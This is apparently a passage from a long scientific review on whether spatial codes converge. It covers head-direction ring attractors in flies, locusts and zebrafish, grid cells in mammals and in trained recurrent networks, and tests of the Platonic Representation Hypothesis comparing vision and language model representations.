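Head-direction cells did not evolve four separate times in rats, mice, bats and fish. Sayre, Narendra and colleagues argue in *Head direction and the evolutionary origins of spatial representation* (2026) that heading circuits are probably ancestral in vertebrates and also in insects. Zebrafish anatomy supports this for vertebrates. The zebrafish circuit resembles the dorsal tegmental nucleus, the lowest known part of the mammalian head-direction system. Both consist of inhibitory neurons, develop from the front segment of the hindbrain and connect with the interpeduncular nucleus.

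Flies, locusts and bees likewise inherited their central complex. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* reports this structure in crustaceans, spiders and velvet worms as well as insects. So the clearest separate comparison is between insects and vertebrates, which gives at most two origins. For two out of two, the calculation in the first section gives a lower bound of 22% on the probability of evolving a ring attractor, or 11% if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5.

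The head-direction circuits of insects and vertebrates may share a single origin. Mei and colleagues infer convergence from the divergence of flies and zebrafish at least 550 million years ago, but a long separation doesn't show that the common ancestor lacked the circuit. Both lineages have kept opsins for at least that long. Sayre and colleagues date the first heading circuits to the Cambrian or possibly earlier. If the circuits arose before the split, insects and vertebrates could have inherited them from their common ancestor.

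The differences in anatomy are better evidence for separate origins. The fly's compass neurons are in the central complex and excite other neurons, while the zebrafish's are in the hindbrain and inhibit one another. It would help to know whether other distant groups, such as octopuses and marine worms, have a heading circuit and where in the brain it is.

### Central complex and basal ganglia

In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that the central complex is homologous to the vertebrate basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. According to *The Tiny Drosophila Melanogaster for the Biggest Answers in Huntington's Disease*, both develop from corresponding parts of the embryonic forebrain and use many related genes, including Pax6. Both also help start, stop and control movement. In *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and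 maintenance of behavioural activity* (2015), Fiore, Dolan and colleagues, including Strausfeld and Hirth, extended the comparison to how the two circuits select and maintain behaviour.

*Decision-making and action selection in insects* argues that, even if Strausfeld and Hirth are right, insects and vertebrates have had so long to evolve more complex senses and behaviour separately that any mechanisms they share could reflect general principles of decision-making. This is reasonable, but it does not rule out inheritance, since a shared mechanism could be inherited, useful or both.

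The zebrafish compass is in the hindbrain, and the main head-direction pathway in mammals runs from the brainstem through the thalamus to the cortex. Since neither is in the basal ganglia, homology between the central complex and the basal ganglia would not be enough to show that the heading circuits are homologous.

Bridi, Ludlow and colleagues, again including Strausfeld and Hirth, make a similar case for the midbrain in *Ancestral regulatory mechanisms specify conserved midbrain circuitry in arthropods and vertebrates* (2020). The midbrain is closer to the zebrafish compass, which lies just behind it. But as with Pax6 in eyes, shared genes can determine where a structure develops without determining how it works. Their claim would be relevant to ring attractors if the inherited genes also specified the connections that keep the bump in place.

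### Different wiring in flies and locusts

The circuits differ in many ways, even among insects:

| | Fruit fly | Desert locust | Zebrafish larva | Rats and mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Central complex | Central complex | Front of hindbrain | Several regions from brainstem to cortex |
| Layout | Closed ring | Open crescent | Rough circle of cell bodies, with connections arranged in a line | No known ring of cells |
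| Compass neurons | 18 groups | 16 groups | About 50 to 100 cells found | Far more cells |
| Inhibition | Uniform, from separate neurons | Mostly between distant directions, from separate neurons | Between compass neurons that prefer opposite directions | Wiring not yet measured |

Pisokas and colleagues built computer models of the fly and locust circuits from anatomical data. The locust's ellipsoid body is open at both ends, but two kinds of connections together close the loop, so a bump that reaches one end need not get stuck there. Some neurons cross between the two middle compartments of another structure, the protocerebral bridge, and shifting neurons send signals back to their own part of the ring. When the team simplified the wiring, both circuits reduced to a ring with eight repeating units.

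The inhibition differed more. Both species use Delta7 neurons, but in the fly each one inhibits all the others, while in the locust it inhibits only the more distant ones. In the models, the fly's bump settled on a new heading in about half the time the locust's took and could jump there directly, while the locust's bump moved gradually and was less sensitive to noise. When the team gave the fly model the locust's pattern of inhibition, it became about as slow as the locust model.

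The models support the idea that small differences in wiring can trade speed for stability, but their connection strengths came from an optimisation program because nobody had measured them. The source of inhibition in the fly is also uncertain. The model in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* produces a stable bump with inhibition from Delta7 neurons, while Pisokas and colleagues describe another model that uses ring neurons instead.

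Flies and locusts inherited their heading circuit from a common ancestor, so they count as one origin. The circuit's shape and inhibition have since diverged between the two lineages, but both kept a closed loop. This suggests that selection preserved the loop, although it doesn't show that another kind of circuit would have failed. Whether the two species share a solution despite their different wiring depends on how closely two structures must match to count as the same, which a later section discusses.

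### A compass with four neurons

Theorists had generally assumed that a precise ring attractor needs many neurons. In a small network, the bump of activity usually settles at a few preferred positions, like a ball rolling into dips on an uneven track. The animal would then lose its exact heading whenever it stopped, and the bump would not move during very slow turns.

Noorman and colleagues looked for these problems in flies walking in darkness. In several flies, the bump tracked slow turns smoothly and did not tend to drift to particular positions when the fly stopped. They then proved that a small network can store every heading if the excitation, *a*, has exactly the right value. A network of *N* neurons has *N* − 3 such values, so four neurons are enough. For six neurons, the values are 12, 4 and 2.4.

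At these values, the number of active neurons stays constant as the bump moves. One neuron drops out at the back of the bump just as another joins at the front, so no position is more stable than any other. If *a* is 3 instead, a network of six neurons has only six stable headings, 60° apart. When τ is 0.1 seconds, a bump near one of these headings covers half the remaining distance to it in about 0.28 seconds.

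Larger networks tolerate larger errors in *a* and are less sensitive to noise, and both advantages grow in proportion to the number of neurons. A small network can therefore do the task, but a brain that cannot tune its connections precisely may need a large one. It is unclear whether flies rely on exact tuning. Noorman and colleagues suggest that properties of real neurons that the model leaves out could also keep the bump steady.

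### Headings in three dimensions

In most of these experiments, the animal could turn left or right but could tilt its head only a little or not at all, as with a fly fixed above a ball or a rat on a flat floor. Under these conditions, a circuit that normally represents the head's full orientation could still produce a simple ring.

Full orientation has three degrees of freedom, so a single ring cannot represent it. *New developments in the geometry and topology of 3D head-direction coding* (2026) describes the current account, in which the brain combines horizontal direction with tilt relative to gravity, which the inner ear detects. The paper notes that this requires a fairly complex calculation and cites, as an alternative, work on artificial neural networks, which can represent rotations more easily with more than the minimum of three numbers. Such a code would still be continuous, but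 a simple ring would be only part of it.

Few studies have compared ring attractors with other designs, even for turns in one plane. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) finds that updating the heading is the computation a model ring attractor with 25 neurons performs most efficiently. This shows that the network suits the task, but another network might do the task more efficiently. Mei and colleagues tried 1,296 versions of their zebrafish model and found 246 that tracked heading accurately, but all of them used shifting neurons. A survey of small heading networks, with and without ring-like wiring, could show how many other designs would work, as Prinz and colleagues' survey did for the lobster's stomach circuit.

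## Grid cells in brains and in trained networks

An animal that knows its heading can track its position by adding up the direction and length of each movement, which is called path integration. Grid cells probably help mammals do this. A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many places in an environment, arranged in a triangular lattice (also called hexagonal, because each place has six nearest neighbours). Some artificial neural networks trained to track position have developed units with similar patterns. The similarity suggests that two unrelated kinds of system reached the same solution, but the evidence is limited because the animals with well-documented grid cells are all mammals, and many of the networks learned from targets that already contained a preferred spacing.

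### Recordings from rats to humans

In 2005 Torkel Hafting, Marianne Fyhn and colleagues, working with Edvard and May-Britt Moser, described grid cells in rats exploring an open enclosure. The cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, and are grouped into modules. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain that the firing lattices of cells in one module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. A rat has a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.

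This arrangement makes it easy to update the animal's position. When the rat takes a step north anywhere in the enclosure, activity in the module passes to the cell whose lattice lies one step further north. Other neurons combine a grid pattern with a preferred heading, and they could shift the activity much as the shifting neurons do in a fly's compass. In 2008 Burak and Fiete showed that a hand-built network with grid-like activity can track position accurately (*Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*).

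Experiments support this account. Dorrell and Whittington cite connections estimated from recordings, which match the shifts the model needs. They also cite a study in which removing one type of receptor in mice disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and made the mice worse at path integration.

*A spatial transformation-based CAN model for information integration within grid cell modules* lists later reports of grid cells in mice, bats, monkeys and humans. The bats (2011) were crawling, not flying. The monkeys (2012) were looking at pictures, and their cells fired according to where on the picture they looked. The human recordings (2013) came from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains and were moving through a virtual environment.

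These species are all placental mammals, and they inherited the entorhinal cortex and hippocampus from a common ancestor. The simplest explanation is that they inherited grid cells too, so they should count as one origin. For a single origin, the lower bound from the first section is only 5%, so these recordings are almost no evidence of how often other lineages would evolve grid cells.

Comparing relatives can still help explain how a structure works. In some models, grid patterns in rats come from interference between theta oscillations, a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. The bats had grid cells without these oscillations, which suggests the rhythm is not essential.

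### Birds, fish and insects

Evidence from outside mammals could make a better case for convergence. Morandi-Raikova and Mayer (2022) write in *Spatial cognition and the avian hippocampus* that the bird hippocampus is homologous to ours but has a remarkably different structure. *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment* notes that hippocampal damage impairs a homing pigeon's ability to find its loft.

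Several studies have found neurons in birds that resemble place cells, which fire at one or a few places without forming a lattice. *The Role of Hp-NCL Network in Goal-Directed Routing Information Encoding of Bird* reports that most such cells in pigeons fire at several places. *Context-Dependent Egr1 Expression in the Avian Hippocampus* reports that a gene linked to neural activity responded to changes of place in cowbirds much as it does in mammals.

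Evidence for grid cells in birds is weaker. *Neural Substrates of Homing Pigeon Spatial Navigation* (Hough, 2022) lists "pattern, grid, and boundary cells" among the types of neuron in pigeons. To make a convincing case, researchers would have to find a regular lattice and groups of cells that share its spacing and orientation, not just a repeating pattern in a few cells. Even then, birds and mammals might both have inherited the cells from their common ancestor, along with the hippocampus.

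Fish also have neurons that respond to position, and in 2024 researchers reported place cells in zebrafish larvae. Insects have no hippocampus, but desert ants can walk straight home after a long, winding search for food. This requires only the direction and distance to the nest, which two numbers can represent. In leading models of insect path integration, the central complex stores this information by adding up the distance travelled in each direction, without a lattice. If these models are right, path integration does not require grid cells, although a mammal that needs a map of many places may benefit from them.

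### The best lattice and the best ratio

Theorists have used optimality models to explain why grid cells fire in a triangular lattice. The main reason is that equal circles pack most tightly in this arrangement, covering about 91% of a flat surface, compared with 79% in a square one. For the same number of firing places per square metre, neighbouring places can therefore be about 7% further apart than in a square lattice, which makes them harder to confuse. Alexander Mathis and colleagues found that triangular lattices allow the most accurate estimates of position from grid cells.

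A single module cannot identify a position, because its pattern repeats. In 2015, Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian calculated how to combine modules using as few neurons as possible. In their scheme, a module with wide spacing locates the animal roughly, and each finer module narrows the location further.

Suppose each spacing is *r* times the next smaller one. Each module then narrows the possible area by a factor of *r*², which takes a number of neurons proportional to *r*². To improve the resolution by a total factor of *R*, the animal needs ln *R* / ln *r* modules. The total number of neurons is therefore proportional to

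*r*² × ln *R* / ln *r*

This is smallest when ln *r* = 1/2, so the best ratio is √e, or about 1.65. A smaller ratio needs too many modules, while a larger one needs too many neurons in each.

| Ratio between successive spacings | Neurons needed, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 45% more |
| 1.4 | 7% more |
| 1.65 | Minimum |
| 2 | 6% more |
| 3 | 51% more |

For more realistic neurons, Wei and colleagues predicted a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. Dorrell and Whittington give the same range for early measurements in rodents. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) gives a range of 1.2 to 1.5, with a typical value of about 1.4.

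The theory rules out very small and very large ratios, but the minimum is so flat that a ratio of 2 would be nearly as good as the measured one. It is also unclear whether the ratio is constant within an animal, because recording several modules at once is difficult. Dorrell and Whittington mention a model of how modules develop that predicts changing ratios and also appears to fit the measurements well.

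These calculations assumed a grid code with several modules and then optimized its form. Dorrell and Whittington argue that if only accuracy mattered, cells with several irregularly placed fields (the places where a cell fires) would do better. A lattice makes a cell respond identically at many positions, and the other cells in its module don't distinguish those positions either. The shared lattice makes sense mainly because it simplifies path integration.

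### Flying bats and climbing rats

The same reasoning predicts that firing fields in three dimensions should be packed like stacked oranges. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* (2021) tested this in rats exploring a climbing frame, while Gily Ginosar and colleagues tested it in flying bats. Neither study found a regular lattice. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, neighbouring fields in the bats were similar distances apart but had no consistent angles between them. In the rats, even the distances were consistent with a random arrangement.

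The theory's assumptions may not hold in these conditions. In *Probable nature of higher-dimensional symmetries underlying mammalian grid-cell activity patterns*, Mathis, Stemmler and Herz (2015) assumed that an animal needs equal resolution everywhere and in every direction. They noted that an animal living on surfaces might not need a full three-dimensional map, so its code could differ from that of a flying animal. This could explain the rat results, but it is harder to apply to bats, which need to know their position in the air.

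Ginosar and colleagues offered another explanation. They modelled firing fields as particles that repel each other at short distances and attract each other at intermediate ones. On a flat surface, the particles settle into a triangular lattice. In three dimensions, they often get stuck in an arrangement with regular spacing between neighbours but no overall order. If something similar happens in the brain, the lattice may be a by-product of a local rule about spacing. However, the model does not explain why all the cells in a module share one lattice.

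### Networks trained to track position

Researchers can also train an artificial network to track position and see whether grid cells appear. The network is usually recurrent, meaning that its activity at each moment depends partly on its previous activity. It receives a simulated animal's velocity and, usually, the animal's starting position. Training adjusts the network's connections until its output matches a target representing the animal's current position.

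In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to output an animal's *x* and *y* coordinates. Some units developed grids, though often square ones, and others fired in parallel bands. In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to predict the activity of simulated place cells. Roughly grid-like units appeared in a layer with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

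Smoothed random noise can also look like a grid. Sorscher and colleagues later argued that the patterns in Banino's network were no more hexagonal than such noise, which serves as a null model, like the cow in the echolocation studies. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. They interpret this as evidence that grids are an effective code, but it also makes grid-like units poor evidence that a network was trained on path integration.

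In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) obtained much clearer triangular lattices. Their training targets were simulated place cells, each with a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. One way to make this shape is to subtract a broad bump from a narrow one.

The shape matters because it has a preferred spacing. Any pattern of activity can be broken down into waves of different wavelengths. Suppose that the broad bump is twice as wide as the narrow one and that the two have equal totals. If σ is the width of the narrow bump (its standard deviation), the strength of a wave with frequency *k* in the target is

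strength = e^(−σ²*k*²/2) − e^(−4σ²*k*²/2)

This expression is greatest when *k* is about 0.96/σ, so the preferred wavelength, 2π/*k*, is about 6.5σ. If σ, the width of the narrow bump, is 12 centimetres, the wavelength is about 78 centimetres. Without the broad bump, only the first term remains, and it is greatest at a frequency of zero, so a simple bump has no preferred spacing.

Three waves of the preferred wavelength, at 60° to one another, add up to a triangular lattice. If each wave varies between 1 and −1, their sum varies between 3 and −1.5, whereas two such waves at right angles add up to a square lattice that varies between 2 and −2. A unit whose activity cannot be negative therefore loses less of the triangular pattern than of the square one, which helps to explain why Sorscher and colleagues found triangular lattices when they prevented negative activity.

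### More than 11,000 networks

In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues studied how often path integration produces grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated square room with sides of 2.2 metres, varying the type of network, the training method and the target. A network passed the position test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry.

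Most of the networks learned to track position, but few developed even one grid-like unit. An overall percentage would mean little, because it would depend on which settings the researchers tried. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so the search favoured grids. The results for different targets are more informative:

| Target | Did grids appear? |
|---|---|
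| *x* and *y* coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Simple bumps | No |
| Narrow bump minus broad bump | Rarely |
| The same, with each bump scaled to the same total | Sometimes, depending on its width and the random seed |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the scaling of the two bumps was important. Earlier papers described subtracting one bump from another of equal height, but their code scaled the bumps to have equal totals. When the heights are equal, the broad bump outweighs the narrow one and no useful spacing stands out. In a dense search of other relative heights where the theory predicted grids, only one run out of 1,086 did better than the scaled version, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random seeds failed.

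Even the networks with grids differed from a rat's brain. They usually had only one module, and its spacing increased with the width of the target, so the researchers had chosen the spacing when they chose the target. Real place cells also have firing fields of different sizes, and many fire at several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the targets these properties, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared.

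This is strong evidence against the claim that path integration alone forces grid cells to develop, because thousands of networks did the task without them. Grid cells could still become necessary when a brain has further demands to meet.

### The reply and the rerun

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that grids emerge "precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, the failures were expected because most of the networks had targets without a suitable preferred spacing. They also argued that the scaled targets were robust and that simple bumps could produce grids under certain conditions.

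Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) tested these points in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. The reply had varied the target's width from 11 to 13 centimetres. When they varied it from 8 to 20 centimetres, grids still depended heavily on the width, even in networks as large as the reply's. For simple bumps, the code released with the reply produced square lattices in a more complex network with 50% dropout. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without making the network worse at tracking position.

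They also found that preventing negative activity increased both triangular and square patterns, although under the theory it should favour triangular ones. So even with the right kind of target, the theory did not reliably predict what a trained network would do.

The two teams agree that the training target matters, but they draw different conclusions. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), Sorscher and colleagues still list among their highlights that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues are right that this leaves out the target, which is crucial. They point out that networks with no velocity input, and so no way to path integrate, can also develop grids when trained on the same targets.

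Sensitivity to the settings is a weaker objection because, as Dorrell and Whittington say, the brain could use the settings that work. A more serious problem is that nobody has observed place cells with the inhibitory surround that the theory needs. If researchers found them, the target would reasonably describe something the brain has to produce, instead of the designer's choice.

When researchers use the special targets in these networks without path integration, the lattices fall into two groups with orientations 30° apart. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module. The lattices themselves seem to come from the targets, since they appear without path integration.

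The resemblance between networks and brains may still be superficial. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies of networks with grids in which the units that fire in bands do the path integration. These networks can track position without their grid units. In a 2025 analysis, Chu and colleagues explain that such a network splits movement into two directions and tracks each with a ring attractor. The special target then produces grids from the bands. In mammals, by contrast, evidence suggests that grid cells take part in the path integration.

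### When grids are the best code

Theorists have since looked for conditions that produce grids even when the targets don't contain them. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best pattern of activity for different requirements, keeping activity non-negative and its total strength fixed. They used two measures of how well a code distinguishes positions. The linear measure keeps rewarding a code for further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart, while the nonlinear one rewards it only for separating positions that are still confused.

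| Measure of accuracy | Best code without path integration | Best code with path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

The table applies only when neurons are scarce. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells were best in every case. So grids with several modules were the best code only when the system had to integrate its path, distinguish many positions with few neurons and use a nonlinear measure of accuracy. These demands are more plausible than a target with a built-in spacing, and they explain why path integration alone was not enough.

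But these results also depend on the designers' choices. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the nonlinear measure that Dorrell and colleagues introduced. Because the models share this measure, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separately designed models would be. Neither model reproduces the neurons that combine a grid pattern with a preferred heading.

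One published review of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* argues that if researchers fix the task and the biological limits in advance and grids emerge, the result supports the idea that grids serve that task. Researchers who already know what grid cells do can instead adjust the limits to find out which ones produce grids. But if they adjust the limits until grids appear, they cannot then use the grids as evidence about the task.

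*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict its future sensory state from its movements. The paper reports that grids emerge in the network "without being explicitly engineered" and calls them a convergent solution. To show that prediction requires grids, researchers would have to find out how often networks predict equally well without them.

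*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) reports both grid cells and place cells in one network trained to predict what it will sense next from distorted earlier observations and its own movements. Each unit only excites or only inhibits others, as most real neurons do. Under some conditions, place cells dominate, so this task does not always produce the same balance between the two.

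A useful next experiment would use a target with no preferred spacing, keep the task and target fixed, and vary only the number of units. If Dorrell and Whittington are right, networks with few units should develop grids, and those with many should develop place cells instead. The researchers should decide what counts as a grid before training and report every network that tracks position, including those without grids.

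## Similarity of representations across trained networks

Grid cells are easy to recognise because each has a distinctive firing pattern. Most units in large trained networks have no such pattern, so researchers usually compare whole networks by checking whether they respond similarly to the same inputs. In 2024, a group at MIT reported that this similarity grows as networks become more capable, even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. That would suggest that very different kinds of training lead to the same structure. Several groups have since re-examined the result, and much of their disagreement is about how to measure similarity.

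### Comparing two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, the activities of its units. To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether inputs that produce similar responses in one network also do so in the other. They cannot compare the lists number by number, because the networks may have different numbers of units, and the fifth unit in one has no particular counterpart in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give images to the vision model and the images' captions to the language model.

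Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. Let **x**ᵢ be the first network's response to input *i*, minus its average response, and let **y**ᵢ be the same for the second network. The similarities between inputs *i* and *j* are

*K*ᵢⱼ = **x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ = **y**ᵢ·**y**ⱼ

and the score is

CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs. CKA is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional.

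Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the *k* inputs closest to each input. If *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the sets of neighbours of input *i* in the two networks, the score is

overlap = (1/*n*) Σ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*

The two scores can give opposite results. Suppose three networks each have a single unit, with these activities:

| Input | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
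| Cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse | 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Cow | 4 | 24 | 4 |
| Car | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Lorry | 21 | 4 | 23 |
| Bus | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Van | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| **CKA with A** | 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| **Overlap with A (*k* = 1)** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one unit per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units' activities. Network B gives every input the same nearest neighbour as A does, but it puts cars close to cats and far from buses. Network C separates animals from vehicles, as A does, but every input has a different nearest neighbour from the one it has in A.

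### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same underlying structure.

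Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models of different designs, many of them trained on synthetic images. They tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and measured neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places, with *k* = 10. Models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations than weaker models did.

They then compared vision models with three families of language models, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Networks process an input in layers, and it was unclear which layers should match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models.

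The overlap reached only 0.16, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each input's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. Overlap was also higher for CLIP, a vision model, so some of the closest matches involved a model trained on text as well as images.

Huh and colleagues also cited experiments that join part of one network to part of another. A single linear layer can connect a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to answer questions about images. This shows that researchers can translate between the two models, but because a linear layer can stretch and rotate the vision model's responses, it doesn't show that the models arrange inputs in the same way.

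They proposed three causes of convergence:

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, just as each added demand on a jaw or a nerve circuit rules out some designs.
- **Larger networks.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to reach it.
- **Simplicity.** Training favours simple solutions, and the preference may be stronger in larger networks.

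These causes are plausible, but comparing existing models cannot separate them, because the models differ in several ways at once.

Huh and colleagues also described an idealized world in which they could prove convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together or were picked at random. The best such network makes the similarity between observations *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

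ln [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))]

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a pair of nearby observations consists of *a* and *b*. If *a* and *b* each make up 1% of observations and 0.1% of nearby pairs, they occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, and their similarity is ln 10, or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so both networks learn the same similarities.

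Real images and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may not capture the experience of watching a total eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They found that more detailed captions increased the overlap between image and text representations, as expected if missing information was partly limiting it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the choice of measure. The team first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They chose neighbour overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but their main evidence for a shared representation therefore comes from a measure that leaves out most of the distances within that representation.

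### Similarity expected by chance

Even unrelated networks share some neighbours by chance. If someone shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one network is equally likely to be any of the *n* − 1 other inputs in the other network. The expected overlap is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1), which is about 0.01 for *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, however large the networks are.

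Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA grows with a network's width (its number of units) relative to the number of inputs. A very wide network with random activity represents every input as about equally unlike every other. Two such networks have almost the same table of similarities, with high values where an input is compared with itself and values near zero elsewhere, so they get a high CKA score even though their activity is unrelated.

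For two networks with *d* units each, all responding randomly and independently, the chance level of CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, this gives:

| Units in each network | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers the chance level of CKA. But larger models are usually wider, so raw CKA can rise with model size even if the models are no more alike.

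Choosing the best pair of layers inflates the score further. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of a misleadingly high score, at least one of 10 pairs would have such a score 40% of the time, and at least one of 100 pairs would more than 99% of the time. A 12-layer vision model and a 24-layer language model have 288 pairs. Neighbouring layers respond similarly, so the pairs are not independent, but the highest score still tends to be higher for deeper models.

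Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of images and captions many times. After each shuffle they repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a threshold, *t*, that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded, and converted each real score, *s*, to

calibrated score = (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

or to zero if *s* was below *t*. The shuffled captions serve as a null model, like the cows in the echolocation studies.

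### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 images and captions. For CKA, the correlation between the score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Most of the trend also disappeared for other global measures, which use all pairs of inputs. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

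A version of CKA that counts only very similar inputs showed no agreement after calibration. The models therefore seemed to agree on which inputs were close together but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues proposed that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because networks that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbour. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern between video and language models, although the trend in neighbour overlap was clear only for the larger video models.

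*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, suggests that the reported alignment may partly reflect random or spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. Shuffling makes pure chance a poor explanation for the neighbour overlap, but it cannot rule out that both models respond to some incidental regularity in the data.

### Fifteen million images

An input's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very close. If a collection contains only a few photographs of cars, a car photograph may have the same neighbours in two models because the collection contains nothing more similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 inputs and looking for their neighbours in much larger collections.

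With the original collection, the overlap between DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, and OpenLLaMA was 0.135 at *k* = 10. With 15 million images and captions, it fell to 0.008, or about one shared neighbour for every 12 inputs. The team explains that, with more cars in the collection, a vision model might match cars in the same pose while a language model matches captions about the same make. Most of the matches they examined in the larger collections were near-duplicate images they had failed to remove.

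In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when *k* was always 1% of the collection. The agreement that Gröger and colleagues called local was therefore about fairly broad groups of inputs.

Koepke and colleagues also tested the 2024 trend on 55 language models, including newer and stronger ones. When they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, alignment with DINOv2 levelled off. The line fitted to the 2024 models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than using their average for every model. When they ranked the models by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion, the trend partly continued. They compared the language models only with a few sizes of DINOv2, so they could not say what would happen if vision models also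 improved.

In another experiment, they paired each image with several captions, or each caption with several images, and the overlap in nearest neighbours fell. They attribute the drop mainly to a flaw in the measure. An image's nearest neighbour may be another image with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour belongs to a different image.

### Spanning trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) raises a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. CKA is global and uses distances, while neighbour overlap is local and uses only the neighbours' identities. Either difference could explain why only one of the two trends remained after calibration.

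They therefore needed a global measure that ignores the size of distances, and used the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that joins all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. To build it, a program adds the shortest links first and skips any link between inputs that are already connected. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than expected by chance, and the score generally rose with model size. The score also correlated almost perfectly with neighbour overlap (0.968). You et al. concluded that networks converge on the relations between inputs at both local and global scales.

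They then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight of

weight = e^(−|ln(*d*₁/*d*₂)|/τ)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is about 0.91 at τ = 1 but 0.39 at τ = 0.1. Calibrated neighbour overlap fell to 86% of its original value at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and 6% at τ = 0.01, and the tree scores fell slightly further at each step. Any mismatch in distance must lower these scores, so the more informative result is that the trend with model size also became weaker. You and colleagues take this to mean that the main contrast is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure.

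### Ordering the tests by strength

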